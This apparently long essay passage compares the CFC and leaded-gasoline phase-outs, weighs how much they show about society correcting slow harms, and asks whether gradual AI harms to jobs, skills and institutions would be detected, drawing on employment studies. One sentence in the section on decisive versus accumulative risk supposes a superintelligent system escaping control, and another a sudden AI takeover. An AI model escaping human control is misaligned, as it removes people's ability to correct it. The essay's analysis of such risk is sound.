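A denser network of stations would help with both problems, but the World Meteorological Organization warned in September 2026 that the number of ground stations tracking the ozone layer was shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Many of these stations are not equipped to measure CFCs or HFC-23. But ozone stations and stations that measure those gases both depend on someone paying for the same measurements year after year, as Britain did at Halley Bay.

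In Kigali, governments discussed new stations for measuring the controlled gases in regions that have few, especially in the Global South. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they agreed that the gaps mattered but couldn't settle the arrangements for potential host countries, and adopted no decision. They discussed funding, data ownership and liability. A host country might have mixed feelings about a station that could reveal emissions from its own factories.

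Governments also failed to agree on better licensing, reporting and measures against illegal trade, even on a voluntary basis. They will discuss the subject again in 2027.

The treaty's parties did agree that the Multilateral Fund for developing countries will have $695 million for 2027 to 2029, down from $965 million for the previous three years. The treaty's technical experts had estimated that countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, allAfrica reported, so the fund will cover 41 to 57 per cent of that.

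The shortfall may matter less at first than it appears. Of the $695 million, $335 million was left over from earlier years, so in some countries the immediate obstacle was probably spending the money rather than getting it. The Secretariat calls the package adequate. But rich countries promised only $360 million in new contributions, and the leftover money won't be available again once it is spent.

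The Secretariat's budget is under strain too. It warned in 2026 that if only three-quarters of contributions arrived and it kept spending 85 per cent of its budget, its cash would fall below the required reserve by 2031 and it would "be unable to operate in support of the parties". An organisation has reasons to describe its finances pessimistically before a budget negotiation. Even so, chlorine will not return to its 1980 level for another forty years or more, and monitoring will have to continue until then.

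### Leaded fuel in aircraft

The standard fuel for small piston-engine aircraft is called 100LL, for "low lead." It may contain up to 0.56 grams of lead per litre, or about 2.1 grams per US gallon. That is more than the EPA's first limit for car fuel, which was an average of 1.7 grams per gallon in 1975.

The EPA estimates that piston aircraft released about 470 US tons of lead in 2017, less than a third of one per cent of what American cars released in the peak year of 1970. But this was around 70 per cent of all the lead entering the country's air, and much of it falls near airports. Sammy Zahran and colleagues studied blood tests from children living around Reid-Hillview Airport in San Jose, California, and found that those who lived closer to the airport had more lead in their blood. Levels also rose with air traffic. Poverty could explain the link with distance, since poorer families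 often live near airports, but it would not by itself make lead levels rise and fall with the number of flights.

Lead has lasted longer in aircraft fuel because of safety. Some aircraft engines have such high compression that they need fuel with a very high octane rating, and knock that would annoy a driver can destroy an engine in flight. These engines are a minority, but they burn most of the aviation gasoline. Small airports often have only one tank for it, so they stock the leaded grade, which every aircraft that runs on gasoline can use.

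Regulation has moved slowly. The environmental group Friends of the Earth petitioned the EPA in 2006 to rule on whether lead from aircraft endangers public health. The agency concluded in October 2023 that it does. The finding requires the EPA to set emission standards for aircraft engines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to regulate the fuel, but it doesn't itself limit lead emissions.

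In May 2024, however, Congress required airports that had sold 100LL, the leaded aviation fuel, in 2022 to keep offering it until the end of 2030, unless an unleaded fuel that suits nearly all piston aircraft becomes available there sooner. Congress wanted to prevent airports from dropping leaded fuel before pilots had a safe alternative, as Santa Clara County had done at Reid-Hillview in 2022. The FAA and industry have also set 2030 as their target for eliminating leaded aviation fuel. California has banned its sale from January 2031.

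The European Union put tetraethyl lead on its list of substances that require authorisation, and since 1 May 2025 companies have been allowed to use it only if they have an authorisation or applied for one in time. Companies must therefore justify continued use as an exception, much as Yandell Henderson proposed in the 1920s, whereas American law still treats the leaded fuel as the default.

The FAA approved an unleaded fuel called G100UL for nearly all piston aircraft in 2022. Some owners have since reported that it damaged paint and sealants, but its maker disputes that the fuel is at fault. Meeting the 2030 date therefore depends on a replacement that airports and aircraft owners will trust, and the history of lead in cars suggests that such dates often slip.

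### Lead in soil, food and batteries

Even after the last aircraft switches to unleaded fuel, old lead will remain in the soil. Gabriel Filippelli and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 15,000 soil samples from American homes, most of which residents had sent in. About a quarter contained more than 200 parts per million of lead, the level at which the EPA now advises a closer look at residential soil. Old paint and industry are sources of this lead, as well as exhaust. People who suspect a problem may be more likely to send in a sample, so the true share could be lower.

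Soil can become cleaner within two decades, even though lead is an element and does not break down. Howard Mielke and colleagues mapped soil lead across New Orleans twice, about fifteen years apart. The median soil level fell from 99 to 54 parts per million, and the median blood lead level of the city's children fell by about two-thirds. Cleaner soil may have covered the lead, or rain may have washed it away. Hurricane Katrina also flooded most of the city between the surveys, so other cities may not see the same improvement.

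The largest remaining lead exposures are in poorer countries, and most have little to do with gasoline. UNICEF and the environmental group Pure Earth estimated in 2020 that about 800 million children, one in three worldwide, had at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. More than four-fifths of the lead the world uses goes into batteries, and small workshops in many countries break up old ones by hand and melt down the lead in the open. Families also take in lead from paint, glazed pottery and aluminium pots cast from scrap.

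Turmeric was an important source of lead exposure in Bangladesh. Traders had been brightening the roots with lead chromate, a yellow pigment, and in 2019 researchers led by Jenna Forsyth traced the lead in pregnant women's blood to this practice. The government publicised the finding, fined sellers and tested spices in the markets. The share of turmeric samples containing lead fell from 47 per cent in 2019 to zero in 2021. The problem was unusually easy to fix, because the pigment served only to improve the colour and officials could detect it on the spot with a hand-held scanner.

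Battery recycling will be harder to clean up, because it recovers a valuable metal and gives many poor people an income. In September 2024 the American aid agency USAID and UNICEF launched the Partnership for a Lead-Free Future, with about $150 million in commitments from governments and charities, but the United States closed USAID the following year.

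## How much can two success stories prove?

CFC production and the use of leaded gasoline in cars have ended, though the clean-up is unfinished, and some optimists see a general rule in such endings. Scott Adams, the cartoonist who created *Dilbert*, gave the boldest version. He wrote that whenever humanity can see a slow-moving disaster coming, "we find a way to ..." As examples, he said that farmers learned to grow more food when Thomas Malthus expected famine, oil companies kept finding oil, the Cold War never became a nuclear war, and the American budget deficit shrank when people expected debt to ruin the economy.

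Leaded gasoline fits this rule badly. William Mansfield Clark described the danger four months before the first sale, and the disaster happened anyway. Adams could reply that humanity as a whole didn't see it coming in 1922, since most experts were unconvinced. But if seeing a disaster only counts once people act on it, no case could ever disprove the rule, and it can't help us judge the next warning.

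### Do people sleepwalk into disasters?

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, the philosopher Stefan Schubert (2016) makes the weaker claim that forecasters tend to underestimate how hard people will work to prevent a disaster. He calls this error "sleepwalk bias." Karl Marx, for example, predicted that the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution.

Schubert suggests two causes: extending a trend takes less thought than working out how people will respond to it, and people confuse predictions of what will happen with warnings of what will happen if nobody acts. The simulations of a world that kept using CFCs are such warnings.

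A prediction can also defeat itself by frightening people into action. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a later essay that builds on Schubert's, recommends giving separate forecasts for a world that responds and a world that doesn't. One of its readers pointed out that a single forecast can still be accurate if forecasters account for its effect. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 60 per cent when experts call it impossible, and falls by half a percentage point for every point they add to their forecast. If they forecast 40 per cent, they will be right, because their forecast lowers the chance from 60 to 40. If they forecast 10 per cent, the chance will still be 55. So experts weren't necessarily alarmists if a disaster they predicted didn't happen, and reassuring forecasts can do harm. Schubert warned that optimistic predictions may be self-defeating too.

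Commenters under his post offered counterexamples. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War and failed. The crew of the Titanic had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats but didn't. Others criticised Adams's list. Malthus had described what would happen if the population grew without limit, but its growth was limited. The Soviet Union fell apart to almost everyone's surprise, after several near-launches of nuclear weapons, so the end of the Cold War hardly shows that people foresaw a disaster and avoided it.

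Schubert replied that he had never said people don't sleepwalk into disasters, only that they do so less often than forecasters expect. He also distanced himself from Adams, writing that sleepwalk bias is one reason to think forecasts are too pessimistic and that stronger reasons might point the other way. So his claim is easier to defend than Adams's, but someone could accept it entirely and still be very worried about a particular harm.

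### Bets that civilization can afford to lose

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts much of the optimists' history but not their conclusion. In *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023), an essay about AI, he grants that society mostly recovered from leaded gasoline and CFCs. He thinks a world where people invent fuels and refrigerants, and sometimes cause harm, is far better than one where they never try. But he argues that nobody should stake everything on one bet, however good, and that pursuing a technology that could destroy the world is such a bet.

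The Kelly criterion in his title is a formula for what share of their money a gambler should stake on a favourable bet that can be repeated. For example, a bet on a fair coin might pay back three times the stake on heads and nothing on tails. A gambler who stakes everything ten times in a row ends up, on average, with almost 58 times the starting sum. But that average comes entirely from a 1 in 1,024 chance of multiplying the money by 59,049, and in every other case the gambler loses everything. Under the Kelly formula, the gambler stakes a quarter of their current money each time, and after five heads and five tails has 80 per cent more than at the start.

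On this view, the two phase-outs are evidence that civilization can survive some of its mistakes, but they can't show that it would survive a much larger one. The historical record can't include a fatal mistake either, because no one would have survived to record it.

One objection is that people develop a technology by taking many small risks, and can take larger or smaller ones as they see the results. That works only if they see the results of one risk before taking the next. Herbert Needleman's main findings came after drivers had burned leaded gasoline for more than fifty years, and by the time anyone saw the ozone hole, decades of further damage were unavoidable.

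### Choosing cases by how they ended

As one of Schubert's commenters pointed out, testing his idea properly would take a representative sample of warnings. Such a sample is hard to assemble. People often cite CFCs and leaded gasoline because those cases ended well, so the two aren't a representative sample, and this selection effect can remove most of their value as evidence.

Suppose society eventually fixes either 90 per cent of slow harms or 30 per cent. A researcher picks two harms at random and finds that society fixed both. The chance of this is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 at the higher rate and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 at the lower rate, so the finding favours the higher rate by 9 to 1.

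Now suppose a debater searches history for two harms that society fixed. Even a society that is bad at correcting its mistakes fixes some of them, so the debater would find two examples whether society is good or bad at it. Finding them is therefore not evidence for either view.

Most real citations probably fall between random selection and selection for success. Suppose there is an even chance that the debater picked each case because it was a success, and that otherwise the case came up at random. The chance that it is a success is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 if civilization is a good corrector and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 if it is a poor one. For two such cases, the ratio in favor of a good corrector is (0.95 ÷ 0.65)², or about 2.1 to 1.

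| How the two cases came up | Odds for the good corrector | Belief in the good corrector, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Even chance, for each, that someone picked it for its ending | 2.1 to 1 | 68% |
| Someone picked both for their endings | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Even the 9 to 1 ratio is too high, because it treats the two cases as independent. Thomas Midgley had a part in both, which *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline*, from Our World in Data, notes has earned him the name "one-man environmental disaster." DuPont made both products, and the EPA restricted both in the 1970s. If the second case added no evidence beyond the first, the ratio would be only 3 to 1.

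In 2012, UNEP assessed progress towards 90 environmental goals that governments had agreed on. It found significant progress on only four (United Nations, 2012): ending ozone-depleting substances, removing lead from fuel, improving water supplies, and research to reduce marine pollution. There was some progress on 40 goals and little or none on 24. Eight problems had got worse, and there was too little data to judge the other 14 goals. A debater who cites ozone and lead is therefore choosing two of the four best results out of 90. Even if a society had only a 5 per cent chance of fixing each harm, it would have a 94 per cent chance of at least two successes among 90 independent cases.

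The 90 goals are not a random sample either. A panel of 20 government representatives selected them as the most important, and governments have little reason to set goals for problems they have already solved, so the list probably leans towards hard cases. The scorecard's companion report, UNEP's *Measuring Progress* (2012), adds that goals with specific, measurable targets did better, and gives ozone and lead as examples. Such targets may help, but they are also easier to set for a problem with a well-known source, such as lead in gasoline, than for one like desertification.

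The general picture has not improved much since then. According to PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency's *Scenarios for the Seventh Global Environment Outlook*, UNEP's latest Outlook concludes that the world is not on track to meet its goals on climate, biodiversity, land and pollution.

Even a complete list of known harms would leave out the ones that nobody has noticed. A list drawn up in 1970 would have omitted CFCs. If society notices half of all slow harms and fixes 90 per cent of those, it fixes only 45 per cent in total, but its record on known harms looks excellent.

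Time can also make the record look too bad. Leaded gasoline would probably have been a failure on the same list, since nearly every country still sold it then. Some of today's apparent failures may also turn out to be slow successes.

### What can the delays show?

When a debater picks two cases because they ended well, how long the responses took is better evidence than the fact that they succeeded, because the debater didn't choose the cases for their speed. But a harm that takes 150 years to fix may not be on anyone's list of successes yet, so finished cases tend to make correction look faster than it is.

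Side by side, with two possible starting points for lead, the lags are:

| Starting point | First federal limits in the US | US phase-out | End worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline, from Clark's letter of 1922 | 51 years | 74 years | 99 years |
| Leaded gasoline, from Clair Patterson's paper of 1965 | 8 years | 31 years | 56 years |
| CFCs, from Molina and Rowland's paper of 1974 | 4 years | 22 years | 36 years |

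(The last column covers road vehicles for lead and the 2010 production deadline for CFCs.)

In response to his commenters, Schubert listed conditions under which people are more likely to sleepwalk:

- The disaster arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- People can't observe it well, or can't tell whether it will happen.
- They can observe it, but it doesn't seem urgent enough to displace other concerns.
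- Conflicts get in the way, or each party leaves the work to others.
- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

Judging by the fourth condition, leaded gasoline should have been politically easier to phase out than CFCs, but it took much longer. A country that banned leaded gasoline kept most of the benefit for itself, whereas countries had a reason to leave protecting the ozone layer to others.

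Visibility explains more, because the ozone hole appeared within about ten years and made a striking picture in the newspapers, while a child who had lost a few IQ points looked like any other child. Olson and Rejeski (2018), in *Slow Threats and Environmental Policy*, count ozone depletion among the threats that emerged fairly rapidly, unlike most environmental problems, in which hardly noticeable changes add up over time. If they are right, lead is the better guide to slow harms, and the CFC phase-out is less typical, though better known. But Americans gave up CFC spray cans years before anyone saw the hole, so its sudden appearance can't be the whole explanation.

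The table suggests that the period mattered too. Counted from Patterson's 1965 paper, the American response to lead was only moderately slower than the response to CFCs. Most of the extra delay came before then, when industry controlled the research and federal officials had no power to restrict the fuel. By 1974 the United States had an environmental agency, a strong Clean Air Act and campaigners experienced in fighting pesticides.

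The EPA has since taken 17 years to rule on a petition about lead in aircraft fuel, which counts against the optimistic view that society has learned to respond faster. Luck also shortened both lags, because smog rules happened to require unleaded fuel and a dispute about airliners had prepared chemists for the CFC problem. The two histories differ in so many ways that nobody can tell from them alone how much each difference affected the speed of the response.

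### How many alarms were false?

A society could end every harmful practice by banning whatever anyone warned about, so judging how well it corrects its mistakes also requires knowing how often it acts on false warnings.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, looked into this for the European Environment Agency, an EU body. They collected 88 cases that other writers had described as over-regulation or needless scares. They accepted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence," defined as 67 to 95 per cent, that the risk was not there. Their list of verdicts adds up as follows:

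| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four genuine false alarms were all American: a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, a long refusal to approve irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra corn because of an expected blight. The 28 real risks do not include leaded gasoline, but they do include the destruction of the ozone layer, which a 1994 book had treated as a false alarm.

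Four in 88 is not the rate at which warnings are false, because more than a third of the cases are undecided and strong evidence of safety is rare. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. The 11 alarms that led to no regulation include plainly false ones, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Some of the "real risks" are debatable too. Many food scientists would object to the inclusion of the flavouring monosodium glutamate. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

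Still, the cases came largely from writers looking for excessive regulation. If governments often banned harmless things, those writers should have found more than four clear examples.

Hansen and Tickner also argue that false alarms do less lasting damage than missed warnings because people discover the mistake sooner. The swine flu case supports this, since the US government vaccinated 40 million people, stopped after reports of a rare nerve disease, and knew by the end of the winter that the epidemic had not come. The case of irradiated food supports it less well, because American regulators gave no new approvals for well over a decade.

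A fairer sample gives a higher rate of false warnings. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how Allan Mazur of Syracuse University re-examined 31 public controversies about technology from 1948 to 1971. Edward Lawless had listed them in a 1977 book, when many were still unresolved. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 invalid. With only 31 cases, the true share of valid warnings could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 75 per cent. Warnings from scientists doing conventional work at orthodox institutions proved true more than twice as often as those from officials or citizen campaigners. Patterson, Molina and Rowland were university scientists who published in ordinary journals.

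If four warnings in ten are false, some delay is reasonable, because research can show which ones are true. This is a fair defence of the years governments spent studying CFCs after 1974, but a poor one of the decades after 1926, when the government left research on leaded gasoline to the companies that sold it.

### What would a fair sample look like?

CFCs and leaded gasoline belong to many groups, including predicted disasters, environmental problems, profitable products and harms with a workable substitute. Each group is a possible reference class, a set of past cases from which to estimate how a new one will turn out. The groups have very different records, and we can't tell from the two chemicals themselves which group is the right one.

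Optimists can cite famous predictions of doom, most of which did not come true, while pessimists can cite the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, two volumes of case studies that deal mostly with warnings people ignored. The editors of the first volume asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. The volumes cover both CFCs and leaded gasoline, in a chapter on ozone by Joe Farman and one on lead co-written by Needleman. The two histories that optimists count as successes therefore also appear in a catalogue of failures.

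The two sides can also disagree about what counts as fixing a harm. Scientists established the dangers of tobacco in the 1950s. Smoking has since declined a great deal in many rich countries, but tobacco still kills millions of people a year worldwide. The response to tobacco can count as a slow success or a continuing failure, depending on whether one looks at one of those countries or the whole world.

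A fair sample would start from a list drawn up before the outcomes were known, as Lawless did for many of his cases. Researchers would decide in advance what counts as ending a harm, and in which places. They would then measure the response lag for every true warning, including forgotten ones. If a harm is still going on, they would keep it in the sample and record its lag as at least the time elapsed since the warning, much as medical researchers treat patients who are still alive when a study ends. Mazur's 18 valid warnings would be a good start, although they all date from before 1972 and had become public controversies, which many slow harms never do.

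The sample would not have to be large. Suppose a researcher draws five harms at random and finds that society fixed four of them. With the same good and poor correctors as before, the ratio is 0.9⁴ × 0.1 to 0.3⁴ × 0.7, or about 12 to 1 in favour of the good corrector. Even with one failure, these five cases would be better evidence for the optimists than CFCs and leaded gasoline would be if those two had been drawn at random.

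## Would harms from AI that build up slowly be noticed?

In both phase-outs, people needed long records to notice a slow harm and trace its cause, though two cases are too few to show how often society corrects its mistakes. The British observers at Halley Bay had nearly thirty years of ozone readings, and Clair Patterson had layers of ice that formed before modern industry. For AI, researchers have good measurements of employment, a few measurements of skill, and very little data on whether people still control the institutions that use it. Even on employment, almost four years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, they could not agree on how much of what they saw was due to AI.

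### Which harms are slow?

People worry about at least four gradual losses:

- **Skills:** Workers and students stop practising what AI does for them, and lose the ability or never acquire it.
- **Jobs:** Employers need fewer people, or stop hiring beginners.
- **Trustworthy information:** Cheap synthetic text and images make it harder to know what is true.
- **Influence:** Officials, managers and voters keep their formal powers while automated systems make more of the decisions.

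In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. In a decisive catastrophe, one overt event, such as a superintelligent system escaping control, destroys civilization or permanently cripples it. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms interact and weaken society's ability to recover, until it collapses from a shock it would once have survived. Slow harms can also be serious without leading to collapse, as those from leaded gasoline were.

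The phase-outs of CFCs and leaded gasoline provide little evidence about decisive risks. Governments took thirteen years to agree on a treaty after Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs, and they could correct the treaty afterwards. In a sudden AI takeover, they would have neither years to respond nor a chance to correct their response later.

Accumulative risk is a closer match, but Kasirzadeh's account also suggests a way monitoring could fail. Suppose a hospital's doctors gradually lose the ability to read scans without software. The software makes up for the loss, so patients do as well as before, and someone who tracks only their health sees no harm. Then the software fails for a week. Doctors who had kept their skills would have managed with difficulty, but these doctors can't treat people safely. The harm comes from the lost skills and the software failure together, and no one could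 have foreseen it from the patients' records or the software's reliability figures.

### Five things that made detection possible

The histories of ozone and lead suggest five conditions for noticing a slow harm and tracing its cause. AI meets them to very different degrees depending on the harm:

| Condition | Ozone | Lead | AI and jobs | AI and skills, information or influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
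| A quantity to measure | Ozone overhead | Lead in blood and teeth | Employment and hiring | Some skills; no agreed measure of influence |
| A record from before | Halley Bay, from the 1950s | None until Patterson studied ice and sediment | Decades of official surveys | Patchy |
| An unexposed comparison | Earlier decades; air outside the polar vortex | None, since everyone carried lead | Jobs that AI affects less, though only roughly | Shrinking as use spreads |
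| A known mechanism | Partly in 1974, fully by about 1987 | Yes for large doses, no for small ones | Several, with opposite effects | Plausible, mostly untested |
| Measurers independent of the producers | Yes | Hardly any before the 1960s | Partly | Partly |

In principle, AI's effects on employment seem easier to detect than the harm from lead was in 1925. Governments have counted workers for generations, and they don't need to invent a cleaner laboratory to do it, as scientists did to measure lead accurately.

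The mechanism by which AI affects employment is harder to test than the one by which CFCs deplete ozone. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), an analysis from the French Treasury, describes two opposing channels. AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates, and it can make workers more productive, which may lead firms to hire more of them. Theory alone therefore can't determine whether employment in an occupation should rise or fall. Economists looking for the effects of AI have no prediction as precise as the one James Anderson tested when he flew instruments into the polar vortex, where the chlorine theory required large amounts of chlorine monoxide.

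Researchers also can't measure each person's exposure to AI. With lead, they could measure how much a particular child had absorbed by testing the child's blood or, as Herbert Needleman did, teeth. Most employment studies give everyone in an occupation the same score for exposure to AI, even though one translator may use it all day and another never.

### Employment as a test case

The most detailed American evidence comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. They ranked occupations by how much of their work language models could do, according to ratings produced with OpenAI's GPT-4, and divided them into fifths.

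Total employment showed no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two-fifths of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent after November 2022, while in the rest it grew by about 10 per cent. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier, the shortfall had been 15 per cent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

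In October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published *Generative AI*, a French study with the Banque de France, the country's central bank. According to *IA générative*, in the trade publication Le Monde Informatique, they combined administrative records of hires and departures with a survey of how firms use AI. By March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include translators and journalists, and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. The researchers estimate the loss at about 75,000 permanent hires a year.

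Economists at Statistics Canada reached a different conclusion the same month, finding "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or caused more people to leave or lose their jobs (CityNews, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, 2026). Young people were finding it harder to get hired, but this was just as true in jobs that AI hardly affects.

| | United States | France | Canada |
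|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Payroll records from one company | Administrative records | Official labour force surveys |
| Period | 2021 to June 2026, with some firms from 2018 | 2019 to March 2026 | 2006 to August 2026 |
| Young workers | 22 to 25 | 21 to 29 | 15 to 29 |
| Measure | Employment | Permanent hires | Hiring rate |
| Jobs more exposed to AI | −11% | −28% | From 3.2% to 3.0% |
| Jobs less exposed to AI | +10% | −7.5% | From 4.0% to 3.3% |

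(All changes are since about November 2022. The Canadian figures compare six-month periods, and the more exposed jobs are those in which AI seems likelier to replace workers than to help them.)

In both the American and French studies, firms hired less rather than dismissing more. In France, departures from permanent jobs fell too, by 23 per cent among young people in the most exposed occupations. This can hide a change. Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 young people, and 200 join and 200 leave each year. If hires fall by 28 per cent and departures by 23 per cent, 144 join and 154 leave. The occupation shrinks by only 10 people, or 1 per cent, in a year, but 56 beginners who would have been hired are still looking. *Generative AI*, the Banque de France's own summary, reports that total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

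If AI leads employers to hire fewer people, the harm is hard to notice without statistics. People who are laid off know which employer did it and when, and they can talk to a newspaper. But someone who applies for forty jobs and gets none can't know which of those jobs an employer would have advertised differently, or filled, without AI.

### Why careful researchers still disagree

The 19 per cent is a gap between two groups, and AI may have changed the comparison group too. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. AI eliminates ten of the exposed jobs, and all ten people find work in the other group. The groups now have 90 and 110 members, a gap of 18 per cent, although everyone is employed. Moves like these may explain part of the American result, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 per cent. They can't explain all of it, since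 employment in every older group grew over the same period, by 11 per cent among those aged 35 to 40.

Robert Kehoe's contaminated control groups made the difference from the exposed groups look too small. The same could happen with AI if job losses in exposed occupations increased competition for other jobs or reduced spending in the economy.

Education is a bigger problem. In firms that Brynjolfsson and colleagues could follow from 2018, young people's employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduced the difference to 9 points, with a margin of error that just included zero.

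Which figure is right depends on why graduates are struggling. If employers have cut back on graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, the adjustment removes a false signal. But AI may affect graduates first because it is good at knowledge that people learn from textbooks. In that case, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for. Adjusting for social class was easier for Needleman, because the lead in a child's teeth does not make the parents poor.

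How much of a decline looks like an effect of AI also depends on the starting date. In Canada, the hiring rate in jobs that involve a lot of coding fell from above 5 per cent around 2020 and 2021 to 2.5 per cent in 2022 and 1.9 per cent in 2026. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the Canadian study, thinks firms may have hired too many programmers during the pandemic and then corrected the mistake. In the American records, exposed and unexposed occupations also diverged before ChatGPT. But by November 2022 the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to the others, so their later decline is more than a return to normal.

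Other things changed at the same time. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, describes research suggesting that remote work makes firms less willing to hire young people. Adjusting for remote work narrows the American gap only from 18 points to 15, and adjusting for interest rates hardly narrows it at all. For Canada, Mehdi also cites tariffs and sudden changes in immigration.

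The Canadian study might also have missed a real effect because it grouped everyone from 15 to 29 together. In the American records, the gap was much smaller at ages 26 to 30 than at 22 to 25, so a broad age group could dilute it. The Bank of Canada found more cause for concern than the country's statistics agency did. It found that unemployed people's chances of finding work had worsened in highly exposed occupations relative to others, while people lost or left jobs at similar rates in both. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, gives the gap as 13.9 percentage points in 2025, compared with 2.2 in 2015–2019. The two Canadian findings are compatible, because when more people compete for the same openings, each has a worse chance even if firms hire as many as before. Comparing 2025 with the years before 2020 also includes any effects of the pandemic.

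The best evidence that AI is responsible for the fall in young people's employment in the United States comes from how people use it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes figures on whether users hand tasks over to Claude or work on them with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over. It did not fall in the same way where users mostly worked with Claude, and in those occupations employment rose slightly for workers over 40. Interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern. But it is much weaker evidence than Anderson's chlorine monoxide readings, because economists can't measure employers' reasons directly.

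Brynjolfsson and his colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal. I think the three studies show only that beginners' prospects have worsened in American and French occupations exposed to AI, and that AI is probably one of the reasons. Nobody knows how much it may have contributed.

### Measuring lost skills

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the clearer warnings about loss of skill. It studied four Polish clinics that began using AI to spot precancerous growths in the bowel, where doctors still did some examinations without it. The share of unassisted examinations in which they found at least one growth fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

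The study did not assign patients at random, and the doctors' workload may have changed, so lost skill may not explain the whole drop. The study was possible because clinics already recorded this detection rate, had figures from just before the change, and still did some examinations without AI. Once a clinic uses AI for every patient, it can no longer measure how well its doctors would do alone.

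Experiments avoid some of these problems. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers work with a programming library that was new to them, and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group given the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent. This shows that people can finish a task with AI and learn less from it, but not how much they would have caught up after a year on the job.

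Influence over institutions is harder still to measure. If loan officers at a bank can overrule a program's recommendations, a fall in the overrule rate from 20 per cent to 1 per cent over five years could mean that the program has improved or that the officers have stopped checking. The bank could find out which by slipping in some recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many the officers catch, but an outsider would need the bank's cooperation to do this.

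### Who holds the data?

For forty years, the companies that sold leaded gasoline paid for most of the research on whether it was safe. Research on AI and jobs is far more open. Universities, central banks and statistics agencies in several countries study it separately and publish conflicting results.

Some of the most useful data has to come from AI companies, because only they can see what people ask their models to do. Anthropic has released several rounds of figures on this, but it decides what to include. The March 2025 round covered only its consumer app, and later rounds added use through other companies' software. Anthropic's own model, Claude, sorted the conversations into those that automate work and those that assist with it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study published by OpenAI, covers consumer accounts but leaves out the business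 accounts that matter most for employment.

The payroll records also belong to a company, ADP, whose clients are larger than typical American firms. About 30 per cent of the records lack a job title. The gap for young workers is also bigger in these records than in national surveys. The surveys may contain too few young people in each occupation to show the gap clearly, or ADP's clients may be unusual. US government records show broadly similar patterns by age and industry, which makes it less likely that the whole result is peculiar to ADP's data.

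Public bodies can measure AI use without help from AI's makers. Genre and Parpais, of the Banque de France, report that in an early 2026 survey of some 7,000 firms, two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees said they used generative AI. Statistics Canada's *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (2026) found that 37 per cent of workers with a university degree had used it in the past year, compared with 7 per cent of those with no more than a high school diploma. The agency noted that comparatively little was known about how many workers use AI and who they are.

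Surveys record who uses AI but little about what they do with it. The companies' logs contain that information, but they don't track what happens to people's jobs. Linking the two for the same people, with their consent and protection for their privacy, would give economists a measure of exposure closer to a blood test for lead. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, as the French researchers did, gives some evidence of its effect on jobs, but growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI, which could hide job losses.

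### Are people watching early enough?

Optimists can reply that researchers are watching AI's effect on jobs more closely than anyone watched lead or CFCs. The first national survey of blood lead in the United States began in 1976, 53 years after filling stations started selling leaded gasoline. James Lovelock measured CFCs over the Atlantic 43 years after Thomas Midgley's team chose the first CFC refrigerant. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues published the first version of their study in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they promise to update the main results every month on a public website. The public is also alert to the danger. In a French survey cited by DG Trésor, 62 per cent of respondents thought AI put jobs at risk.

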